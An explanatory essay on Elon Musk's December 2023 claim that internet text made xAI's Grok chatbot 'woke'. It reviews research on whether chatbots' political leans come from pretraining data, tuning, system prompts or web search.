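# Musk's December 2023 claim that the internet made Grok "woke", and where a chatbot's politics come from

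## What did Musk say about Grok in December 2023, and what was he answering?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in July 2023. It competes with OpenAI's ChatGPT, and in 2023 paying users accessed it through X, Musk's social network, formerly Twitter. Musk had presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", his disparaging word for progressive views on issues such as race, gender and diversity. Soon after the release, users who had hoped for such an alternative complained that Grok gave progressive answers too, and Musk blamed the text it had been trained on.

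On 20 December 2023, Musk replied to Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist popular with conservatives, who had written on X that he used both Grok and ChatGPT a good deal and found Grok "almost as woke" as ChatGPT. "Unfortunately, the Internet (on which it is trained), is overrun with woke nonsense," Musk wrote (Business Today, 2023). He added that Grok was still a beta, or test version, and would get better.

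Peterson's post offered an explanation that retellings tend to leave out. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*, he blamed the "modern corpus of academic text" and concluded that today's language models were "irrevocably corrupt". He also trusted Musk, "unlike OpenAI", not to add an "overlay" of ideology to his products, so he was distinguishing what a model picks up from its training text from what a company adds afterwards. Musk's reply also blamed the training text, but extended the blame from academic writing to the whole internet. He disagreed only about whether the damage was permanent.

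### The order of events

Accounts of Musk's remark about the internet often include a promise he had made twelve days earlier. xAI offered a prototype to a limited number of users in the United States in *Announcing Grok* (2023), dated 3 November. Musk posted on 8 December that Grok had reached all American subscribers to Premium+, a paid tier of X (TechCrunch, 2023).

That same Friday, David Rozado, a researcher who gives political questionnaires to chatbots, posted a chart that placed Grok on the left, close to ChatGPT. Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Outlets have differed on whose post he was answering. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023), which appeared within hours, reports that he was answering Rozado directly. Whoever he was answering, his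 wording makes clear that he was talking about the chart.

Musk's promise to change Grok therefore came first, and his reply, as reported, gave no cause. Gizmodo's summary merges the two exchanges by going straight from the complaints that followed the release to the line about "woke nonsense", as though Musk had been answering those users rather than Peterson.

### What users objected to

One of the first complaints was that Grok answered yes to the question "Are transwomen real women". According to Know Your Meme's *Conservatives Are Worrying That Elon Musk's 'Grok AI' Has 'Gone Woke'* (2023), the user who posted the exchange thought the chatbot might "need some tweaking". A larger conservative account then suggested that "woke programmers" had captured Grok, which would put the blame on xAI's staff rather than the internet. Others disliked its answers about Islam, diversity programmes,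 and whether vaccines cause autism.

The vaccine complaint doesn't belong with the rest. People can agree on every fact about trans women or diversity programmes and still disagree, because the dispute is partly over values and over what words should mean. Whether vaccines cause autism is a question of fact. Large studies have looked for a link and found none, so a chatbot that denies the link is giving the right answer, and nobody needs a theory of political bias to explain it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who writes about AI, had made a similar point about Musk months before. "You have to separate the truth from the politics," he told ABC News, in Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'*

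### How far left was Grok?

Rozado had used the Political Compass, an online test of more than 60 questions that scores respondents from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Both chatbots came out left-leaning and libertarian, with Grok somewhat further left than ChatGPT. *Musk’s AI as ‘far left’ as ChatGPT*, an article from RT, a Russian state outlet with its own motives for covering the story, reported that Grok had picked "agree" for the Marxist slogan "from each according to his ability, to each according to his need" and "strongly disagree" for "the freer the market, the freer the people".

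Musk objected to the test itself. Some of the questions were "outright ridiculous", he wrote, and many "lack any nuance"; one of his examples was whether first-generation immigrants can ever fully integrate. This is self-serving, but he had a point. A test of this kind makes the chatbot choose from a short list running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which is not how most people talk to one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticised an earlier paper on ChatGPT's politics for relying on that format. They found that models were far more likely to answer in an unbiased way when the question was open-ended, according to Willison (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*

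Igor Babuschkin of xAI contacted Rozado within minutes of the post to ask about his methods. At Babuschkin's suggestion, Rozado ran the test again and asked Grok to explain its answers. RT reported that the result moved towards the centre. Rozado agreed that the original chart overstated Grok's political lean.

He didn't withdraw the finding. Several other political quizzes had given similar results, with labels such as "left-liberal" and "progressive". Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes his write-up, in which he thought it clear that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center". Grok is also among the 24 models in a later study, Rozado (2024). The criticism probably casts less doubt on Grok's similarity to ChatGPT than on its exact position, since a crude questionnaire should distort both chatbots' results in much the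 same way. A moderate lean to the left is therefore reasonably well supported and needs explaining, but the format may account for much of the dramatic distance from the centre on the first chart.

### The earlier charge against OpenAI

Before he had his own chatbot, Musk explained this kind of political lean differently. In December 2022, after another user asked OpenAI's chief executive to turn off ChatGPT's "woke settings", Musk wrote that "training AI to be woke" meant training it to lie, and that the danger was "deadly" (Mollman, *Elon Musk touts ‘real-time access to X’ as ‘massive advantage’*, 2023). In April 2023, he told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, Fortune, 2023). According to the summary in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker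 Carlson*, he blamed left-wing experts who program the software.

In that interview, quoted by The Daily Wire, Musk said developers were teaching AI to comment on some things and keep quiet about others, "but not to say what the data actually demands that it say". He was treating the data as truthful and blaming bias on people who stop the model from following it. Eight months later, when discussing his own chatbot, he blamed the data for the bias.

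Both accounts could be true. OpenAI might have pushed ChatGPT to the left on purpose, while xAI only failed to remove a lean that Grok had picked up from the web. But if web text alone can produce a chatbot that scores about where ChatGPT does, ChatGPT's score is much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI trained it to lie. OpenAI had said in February 2023 that it told its reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any biases were "bugs, not features".

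The idea that the text is to blame also predated December. In April, Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that some people already thought ChatGPT had learned mostly from left-leaning material.

### Four places where politics can enter

Judging between these explanations requires knowing how a company makes a chatbot, because political views can enter at four points in the process.

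Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text, mostly from the web, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the piece that actually came next a higher probability, and repeats this across an enormous collection of text. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the opening of an angry editorial, it will tend to produce more angry editorial. Politics can enter through frequency, because if most pages on a subject take one side, continuations on that side become more probable. Musk was pointing to this stage in his reply to Peterson. But developers choose what goes into the training text, so no model learns from the internet just as it stands. xAI (2025) states in its public FAQ that it applies quality filters and removes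 material it does not want its models to learn from.

Tuning covers all the training after that, and it turns the base model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example questions paired with the answers it wants. In preference training, people or other models rate the chatbot's answers, and the training rewards the kinds of answers they rate higher. A political lean can come from the example answers, the written guidelines for raters, or the raters' own tastes, even if nobody intends it. Musk's accusation that OpenAI trained its chatbot "to lie" refers to this stage, as does Peterson's "overlay".

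The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation and the user normally doesn't see. A developer can add an instruction to distrust the news media, for example, and change the chatbot's behaviour without retraining it. Fortune (2025), in a report on later changes to Grok, notes how quickly such an edit can take effect.

The last route is web search. A chatbot that looks up pages or posts while composing a reply draws on what it finds, so its answer to a political question can change from day to day even when the model stays the same. This mattered more for Grok than for most of its rivals in 2023, because xAI advertised "real-time knowledge of the world" through X as its main advantage.

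A questionnaire given to the finished product measures the combined effect of whichever of these are in play, so Rozado's chart could show that Grok's answers leaned left but not where the lean had come from. Musk's promise of "immediate action" on 8 December is a small clue to what he thought xAI could change. The company had described the November version as the best it could do with two months of training, so he can hardly have meant pretraining a new model on different text. It sounds much more like tuning or a new system prompt. Either would be consistent with the lean having begun in the web text, since a developer can correct a problem at a later stage than the one that caused it.

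### What xAI disclosed about Grok's training

The December chatbot ran on Grok-1, and xAI published little about that model's training data. The model card, a short technical description, gives two sources for the release version: the internet up to the third quarter of 2023, and data from the company's "AI Tutors". A support page quoted by Thurrott (2024) describes these tutors as human reviewers, and lists data sets they had "reviewed and curated" as part of the pretraining material. According to the card, xAI then tuned the model with "extensive feedback" from humans and from early versions of Grok-0, its smaller prototype. Musk's parenthesis, "on which it is trained", was therefore accurate but incomplete, because it left out the tuning and the part xAI's own staff played in choosing the data. Any slant in Grok-0 could have passed to Grok-1 through its feedback.

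X stated on the same support page that it had not used its users' posts to pretrain Grok, though the chatbot could search them when answering. The pretraining text therefore didn't include posts from Musk's own network, whatever he meant by an internet "overrun with woke nonsense". X later changed that policy, and its current help page, *About Grok*, says that X may share public posts with xAI for training.

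In March 2024 xAI published Grok-1's raw base model, which could in principle help to separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning. Anyone with enough hardware could now compare the untuned model with the chatbot's recorded answers. Pretraining had ended in October 2023, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), so the company had less than ten weeks for tuning before Rozado's test. But the release did not include the training text, and Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, remarked that xAI revealed little about it beyond "a large amount of text data".

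Musk returned to the subject of training data in 2025, but xAI did not become much more open about it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave the company zero on all 20 of its questions about data. xAI's later *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists broad categories such as scientific text, legal documents and social media posts, but not how much of each was used. Nobody outside the company can therefore measure how much of Grok's training text leaned politically one way or the other. The evidence on Musk's explanation must come mostly from other models and from text collections that researchers can open.

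## Does the text that chatbots learn from lean left, and do they copy it?

In his reply to Peterson, Musk said that progressive views dominate the text on the web, and he assumed that a chatbot ends up with the politics of the text it learned from. Researchers have tested both claims on models whose developers publish their training text.

### How lopsided is the text?

The most detailed count is probably *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, first posted in September 2025 and since revised. They chose three families of open models: OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The models' training text doesn't overlap, so if all the collections leaned the same way, it couldn't be because the developers had used the same files.

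The largest collection, Dolma 3, is about four terabytes, so the researchers used random samples. They aimed for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the others, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document left, right or neutral. The researchers instructed the models to consider a document's wording ("death tax" or "estate tax", for example), the policies it supports, and what it leaves out. "Neutral" covered both non-political documents and political ones that took no clear side.

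Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection.

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
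| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preference training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The final sample from Dolma 3 had 473,837 documents, of which 18,196 leaned left and 10,260 leaned right. About 64% of the documents that took a side leaned left, though the two groups together made up only 6% of the sample. The leftward lean is real, but "overrun" is the wrong word for the collection as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with politics.

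That doesn't refute Musk's point, because a chatbot's answer about trans women presumably depends more on documents about trans women than on recipes. Ceron and colleagues found that the left-leaning documents gave prominence to racial and LGBTQ minorities, gender equality and renewable energy, while the right-leaning ones focused on taxation, markets, Christianity and gun laws. On the subjects that Grok's first critics cared about, the text may well be more lopsided than 64 to 36.

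The labels are also rough. On news articles labelled by human annotators, the two models missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones. If they missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates, the true left-to-right ratio would be closer to 2.3 than to 1.77, and about nine-tenths of the sample would still be neutral. The models also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as partisan. Because nearly all of the collection is neutral, even a much lower rate of such errors would noticeably inflate the political share.

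As a cross-check, the researchers looked at which news outlets the documents came from and again found more from the left. This check was only partly independent, because it covered only documents that the models had already labelled left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets on the researchers' list counted as left-leaning to begin with.

The two tuning collections contain less political text than the pretraining collections, but their political text is far more one-sided. Developers select or generate this material for tuning, so it isn't "the Internet" in Musk's sense.

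### Do models take on the lean?

Ceron and colleagues compared the text with the models' opinions by scoring both on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, social welfare and restricting migration. They scored the models on their answers to 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They reworded, negated and reversed each statement, combined each version with 12 instructions and asked for 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score on a policy ranges from −1 if it always opposes the policy to 1 if it always supports it.

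To score the text, another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. The score is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed, so 75 in favour and 25 against gives 0.5.

The two sets of scores rose and fell together. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation coefficient *r* averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The policies with the most support in the text tended to be those the model supported most firmly.

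This is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Each correlation has only eight points, one per issue, so chance could strongly affect it. Falcon 2's *r* of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's, at 0.66, isn't statistically significant. Pythia, a base model, often failed to give a usable answer. Base models in general answered less consistently than tuned ones, so their scores are an unreliable measure of the effect of pretraining alone.

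The correlation *r* also compares only the pattern across issues and ignores the overall level, so a model whose scores were all double those of its training text would still get a perfect 1. And the four pretraining collections resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model that matches its own training text will therefore match the others almost as well, so the match can't show which text its opinions came from, or even that they came from any of it. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown that the training text causes the models' opinions.

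Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in an earlier, narrower study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* They asked eight chatbots about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and compared the answers with a survey of the American public and with documents about the same cases in five open text collections. The chatbots' views aligned with those in the documents but not strongly with the public's. The researchers found no significant link with tuning data. Only two of the eight chatbots, both versions of OLMo, had learned from exactly the collection the researchers searched. For the others, the researchers used the nearest public substitute or had none.

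Showing that training text causes a model's political leaning requires changing the text and checking whether the leaning changes too. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They continued pretraining each model on left-wing, centrist or right-wing text from Reddit or news outlets, then gave it the Political Compass test. The models generally shifted in the direction of the partisan text they were trained on.

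The largest shift came from training on left-wing Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were much smaller. News text changed RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points on average, and longer training on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes. Neither model is a chatbot (RoBERTa fills in missing words), so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

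Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this more directly, though with Chinese state media rather than left-leaning text. They took Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. For comparison, they trained other copies on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy standard tuning in English.

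After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. The other two collections had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still said yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. So a slant from pretraining can survive ordinary tuning, as Musk's explanation requires.

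The same study also helps explain the 94%, because it shows that a source can supply little of a collection overall but much more of its text on one subject. Waight and colleagues found wording from state-scripted or state-curated news in only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open collection. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

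The newest experiment, reported by Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, deals directly with left and right. It used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using a shared set of 52,304 political articles, the researchers trained one copy of each model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the versions from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Simulated users then argued with the models about statements from the Political Compass. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax rise, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because it extends the power of the state.

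After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments more often than right-wing users', by 13.1 percentage points. After training on Grokipedia, the gap was −1.2 points, or roughly even. The larger model's gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. This measures whose arguments a model accepts, which isn't quite the same as its own opinions, and the researchers warn that their Grokipedia models don't reproduce Grok.

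So a model can pick up a political lean from its training text, as Musk assumed. But all three experiments trained an existing model on a concentrated set of selected text late in its training, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes text from both sides from the start. The experiments therefore don't show how far a ratio of about two to one would shift the politics of a model like Grok.

### ChatGPT's words in Grok's training text

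A chatbot wrote most of Grokipedia, and by 2023 the wider web also contained a good deal of machine-generated text. "The Internet (on which it is trained)" therefore includes text written by machines as well as by people.

On the weekend after Musk promised to make Grok more neutral, a user asked it to modify some malware. Grok refused, citing "OpenAI's use case policy". It told another user to complain to OpenAI's support address, according to Daily Dot (2023). Babuschkin, the xAI engineer who had contacted Rozado about his chart, answered on 9 December that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in Grok's training data. The Hindu also reported him saying that the problem was very rare and that future versions wouldn't have it.

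Babuschkin was explaining a refusal and didn't mention Grok's politics. But if ChatGPT's refusals could reach Grok through web text, its political answers could too, along with any lean that OpenAI's tuning had given them. Musk would then have been right that the lean came from web text, but he would have blamed the internet for something that OpenAI's tuning had created.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, told Ars Technica that he had seen plenty of open models behave as if they were ChatGPT, and that their developers had always tuned them on ChatGPT's output. He thought it more likely that xAI had used tuning data containing ChatGPT's answers than that Grok had picked up the behavior by accident from web data.

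His suspicion looks more plausible now than it did then. In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (The Sun Daily, *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, a technique called distillation. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this and, when the lawyer took that as a yes, said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He didn't say in that exchange which models or when, so his answer doesn't establish how the first Grok came to cite OpenAI's policies.

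In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), a study of 24 chatbots, Rozado considered whether so many chatbots lean the same way because their developers tuned them on ChatGPT's output. He thought it would be surprising if every developer had done this, or had used enough of that output to determine their chatbot's politics.

At most, ChatGPT's answers added to a left lean that web text already had. EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and the Pile has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text of the four pretraining collections.

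### Accuracy or slant?

Some of the Grok answers that users called "woke" were correct, such as those on vaccines and autism. If accurate answers support the left's side more often in current disputes, a chatbot trained only for accuracy will score left of centre, whatever the balance of opinion on the web.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Developers use these models in place of human raters to score text during preference training. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia to score true statements high and false ones low, using four sets of facts that included science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia. They removed the little political material they found in these sets. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement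 with a right-leaning one on the same topic.

The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and data set, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences also leaned left.

The results on individual topics don't fit very well with the idea that the truth leans left. The truth-trained models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. They leaned left most strongly on labour unions, where the argument is largely about interests and values, and less strongly on climate change, where the scientific evidence favours one side much more clearly.

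Fulay and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. They tested whether the true statements shared a style with the left-leaning ones, such as fewer negations, by training a crude model based only on runs of three words. Style could account for the result in one data set but not in the other three. Another language model, GPT-3.5, generated the political statements, which may reflect its own slant. A reward model is only one component of training, so its scores needn't match what a finished chatbot would say. Pythia was also pretrained on the Pile, and training on facts may have brought out associations the model had already absorbed from that left-leaning text, which would favour Musk's claim.

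Hagendorff (2025) makes a much stronger claim in the opinion piece *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that companies train chatbots to be honest and harmless, and that both aims must make them lean left. He reasons that an honest chatbot will follow the expert consensus on climate and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. A harmless one will put avoiding harm and treating people fairly ahead of loyalty, authority or tradition, which conservatives value more. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against safety training.

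Hagendorff's point about honesty is sound for questions of fact. He also cites Fulay and colleagues in support and suggests that scientific consensus probably explains their result, a stronger claim than they were willing to make. His point about harmlessness concerns a choice of values rather than accuracy. He acknowledges that a company could choose other values, so the lean is inevitable only if the company has already chosen the values he describes.

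Accuracy can explain only part of Grok's score, because no body of evidence settles whether to agree with the Marxist slogan that Grok endorsed, and questionnaires like the Political Compass consist mostly of statements of that kind. Hagendorff himself attributes the lean mainly to tuning rather than to text from the web, so on his account Musk blamed the wrong stage of training.

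## How much of a chatbot's politics is set by tuning?

One way to separate the effects of pretraining and tuning is to ask a model the same political questions before and after tuning. If the base model already leans as far left as the chatbot, the lean came from the pretraining text. If it doesn't lean at all, tuning is the most likely cause. Several researchers have tried this, and their main difficulty has been that base models are bad at answering questions.

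### The same model before and after

Rozado made an early comparison of chatbots' politics in December 2023 and January 2024, when he gave 24 of them, including Grok, 11 political orientation tests ten times each. On the Political Compass, the chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social scale, which places the average on the libertarian left. The Nolan Test, one of the 11, placed most of them in the centre, and Rozado could not explain why.

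Rozado then tested five base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, which seems to count against Musk's explanation. But 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with his software's classification of a base model's answer only 56% of the time. The scores were also hardly distinguishable from those produced by random answers, which land near the centre of these tests. A base model that had strong leanings but couldn't follow the format would therefore look much like one with no leanings. Rozado called the result inconclusive.

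Newer base models can be just as hard to test. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave multiple-choice opinion questions to base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. All three picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, regardless of its content, so the researchers didn't score their politics.

Letting the model write freely works better. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) added three methods that do this. He counted phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. He also had another model classify the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate how favourably each model wrote about 290 public figures. On all three measures, the base models leaned left, though much less than the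 chatbots. The base models again scored near the centre on political orientation tests.

This is some support for Musk, but the size of the lean is uncertain. Rozado warns that incoherent text makes the measurements noisy and may weaken any lean they pick up. The phrase count could err the other way, because Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. When he combined the four methods, every base model came out less biased than any of the 20 chatbots he ranked. (A version called Grok Beta was the second least biased of the 20, still with a moderate lean to the left.)

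A model can also score near the centre because its strong left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 before and after tuning. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and set out arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

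Tam also looked inside the model, using a detector trained to tell Democratic from Republican tweets. After tuning, the spread of its scores across the 84 prompts was less than a quarter as wide. Because Tam trained the detector on the tuned model, the base model's scores can't be read as left or right. Tam nevertheless concludes that the partisan associations are still there after tuning but no longer drive the output, so a prompt that signals the user's politics might reactivate them.

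Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Tam suspects that forced-choice questionnaires exaggerate chatbots' politics. But Rozado found that chatbots also lean left in free writing, so the questionnaire format can't be the whole explanation.

### Seven pairs of models

Bladon and Bent (2026) make the boldest claim for tuning in the title of their paper, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared how the base and chatbot versions of seven open models from American, French and Chinese developers judged disputes between countries. In one scenario, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft after it enters its airspace, and the model must choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the options, and asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for a political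 preference.

The preference scores are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, so zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbot version scored +2.91, which means it favoured China by roughly 18 to 1 (e^2.91). According to Bladon and Bent, Qwen's pretraining text was mostly Chinese, so under the simplest version of the theory that a chatbot's politics come from its training text, the base model should already have favoured China.

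Tuning moved the three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, so six of the seven pairs shifted in the direction the developer's nationality would suggest. On a simple count, that result isn't statistically significant, and only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. The models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a preference between countries may arise differently from a view on taxes or abortion. The 18 to 1 odds also depend on how the model is asked to answer. When the researchers asked Qwen to explain its reasoning first, the odds fell to about 2 to 1 and its final choices split almost evenly.

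Most importantly for Musk's claim, Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have hidden leanings that their questions fail to bring out. Tuning might then have revealed an existing preference rather than created one. They think the Qwen result suggests that tuning created the preference, at least for that model.

Telling the Qwen chatbot to answer "as neutrally as possible" reduced its preference for China by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the opposite form. An instruction in the system prompt may therefore offset only part of a chatbot's political lean.

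### How far can tuning move a model?

Tuning on a fairly small amount of text can move a chatbot from the political left to the right. In the same 2024 study, Rozado tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 6.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) to make a model he called RightWingGPT. The text came from conservative magazines such as *National Review*, writers such as Thomas Sowell, and right-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had generated. At around four characters per token, that is under 30 megabytes, compared with four terabytes for the Dolma 3 pretraining collection. RightWingGPT scored on the right in the tests, and a LeftWingGPT built the same way moved left.

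Liu and colleagues measured the effect more precisely. They took 200 questions from surveys of the American public, choosing ones that most Democrats answered one way and most Republicans another. They set half aside and reworded each of the others 25 times to make 2,500 tuning examples. They made 11 versions of this set, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, and tuned the three base models on them.

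Their agreement score is D/(D + R), where D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democratic majority's answer and R is the number on which it gives the Republican majority's. After supervised fine-tuning, the 11 versions of Llama 3.1 scored from 0.00 to 0.99 on the questions covered in the tuning. All 11 started from the same base model and differed only in the answers they were tuned on.

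The tuned models also exaggerated the partisan lean of their examples. Suppose 70% of the tuning answers are Democratic, and the model gives the Democratic answer to 84 questions out of 100 and the Republican answer to 16. Its agreement score is 84/(84 + 16) = 0.84. The amplification score is the agreement score minus the Democratic share, here 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14. For sets with a Republican majority, the subtraction is reversed, so a positive score always means that the model is more one-sided than its examples. With supervised fine-tuning, the three models had average amplification scores between 0.138 and 0.168.

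Part of this amplification comes from how the researchers recorded answers. If a model has learned to put 70% probability on the Democratic answer, and it always gives the likelier answer, it will give the Democratic one every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank but didn't disappear. It also persisted when they mixed general task data into the tuning set. On the 100 questions they had set aside, the models still moved towards the majority in the examples, but generally didn't amplify it. Amplification also largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

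A developer therefore doesn't need tuning text as one-sided as OLMo 3's to get a slanted chatbot.

A model's political lean can also spread to other models through text that has nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues had tuned versions of Llama with opposite politics answer ordinary test questions, including school maths problems, and then tuned smaller models on those answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models ended up closer to the politics of whichever version had supplied the answers. The ChatGPT text in Grok's training data might therefore have carried some of ChatGPT's politics into Grok, even if none of that text was about politics.

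### Why some leans are hard to remove

A company that dislikes its chatbot's politics can tune it again, but the result depends on the method. Liu and colleagues retuned their 11 versions of Llama, which ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. With supervised fine-tuning, a roughly even mix of answers brought every version back to the middle. With direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, an even mix left the versions close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle.

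The methods have different effects because they reward different things. If a share *p* of the examples favour the Democratic answer, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards giving that answer with probability *p*, wherever the model began. An even mix therefore pulls even a strongly partisan model towards 50–50.

Direct preference optimization shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question. It rewards the model for moving towards the better one, compared with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For a single question, the formula is satisfied best when the log-odds of the Democratic answer have changed by

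ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / β

where β is a constant that controls how tightly the training holds the model to the frozen copy. If *p* is 0.5, the logarithm is zero, and the best change is no change at all. A model that began by preferring the Republican answer by 9 to 1 would, in theory, finish the training with the same preference.

When the researchers followed direct preference optimization with a method that rewards the model's own sampled answers, four of the 11 versions of Llama never got back to equal agreement, whatever mix they used. A likely reason is that the method has no better answer to reward when a model gives the same answer every time.

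Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reached a similar conclusion from models' written answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the models' positions, and preference training on two popular data sets barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization did shift the models' positions, but only partially when the preferred side ran against the earlier tuning.

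They also showed that a developer can change a model's politics without meaning to. One small Llama model became more neutral on immigration after tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and more supportive after tuning on Alpaca, a machine-written set of everyday tasks. The creators of both sets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions. Rozado likewise warns against reading his results as evidence that developers slanted their chatbots on purpose.

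### How the text and the tuning can both matter

All this is compatible with the evidence that models absorb a slant from their pretraining text. Pretraining makes a model more likely to express some political views than others, and tuning then determines which ones the chatbot expresses. Tuning can bring out the most likely views, exaggerate them, replace them with a habit of presenting both sides, or reverse them, as Rozado did with RightWingGPT.

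In 2024 Rozado raised the possibility that a chatbot's political lean comes from the pretraining text and shows only after tuning, because tuning teaches the model to answer questions coherently. The tuning itself could then be politically neutral, which would fit Musk's claim that the internet made Grok "woke".

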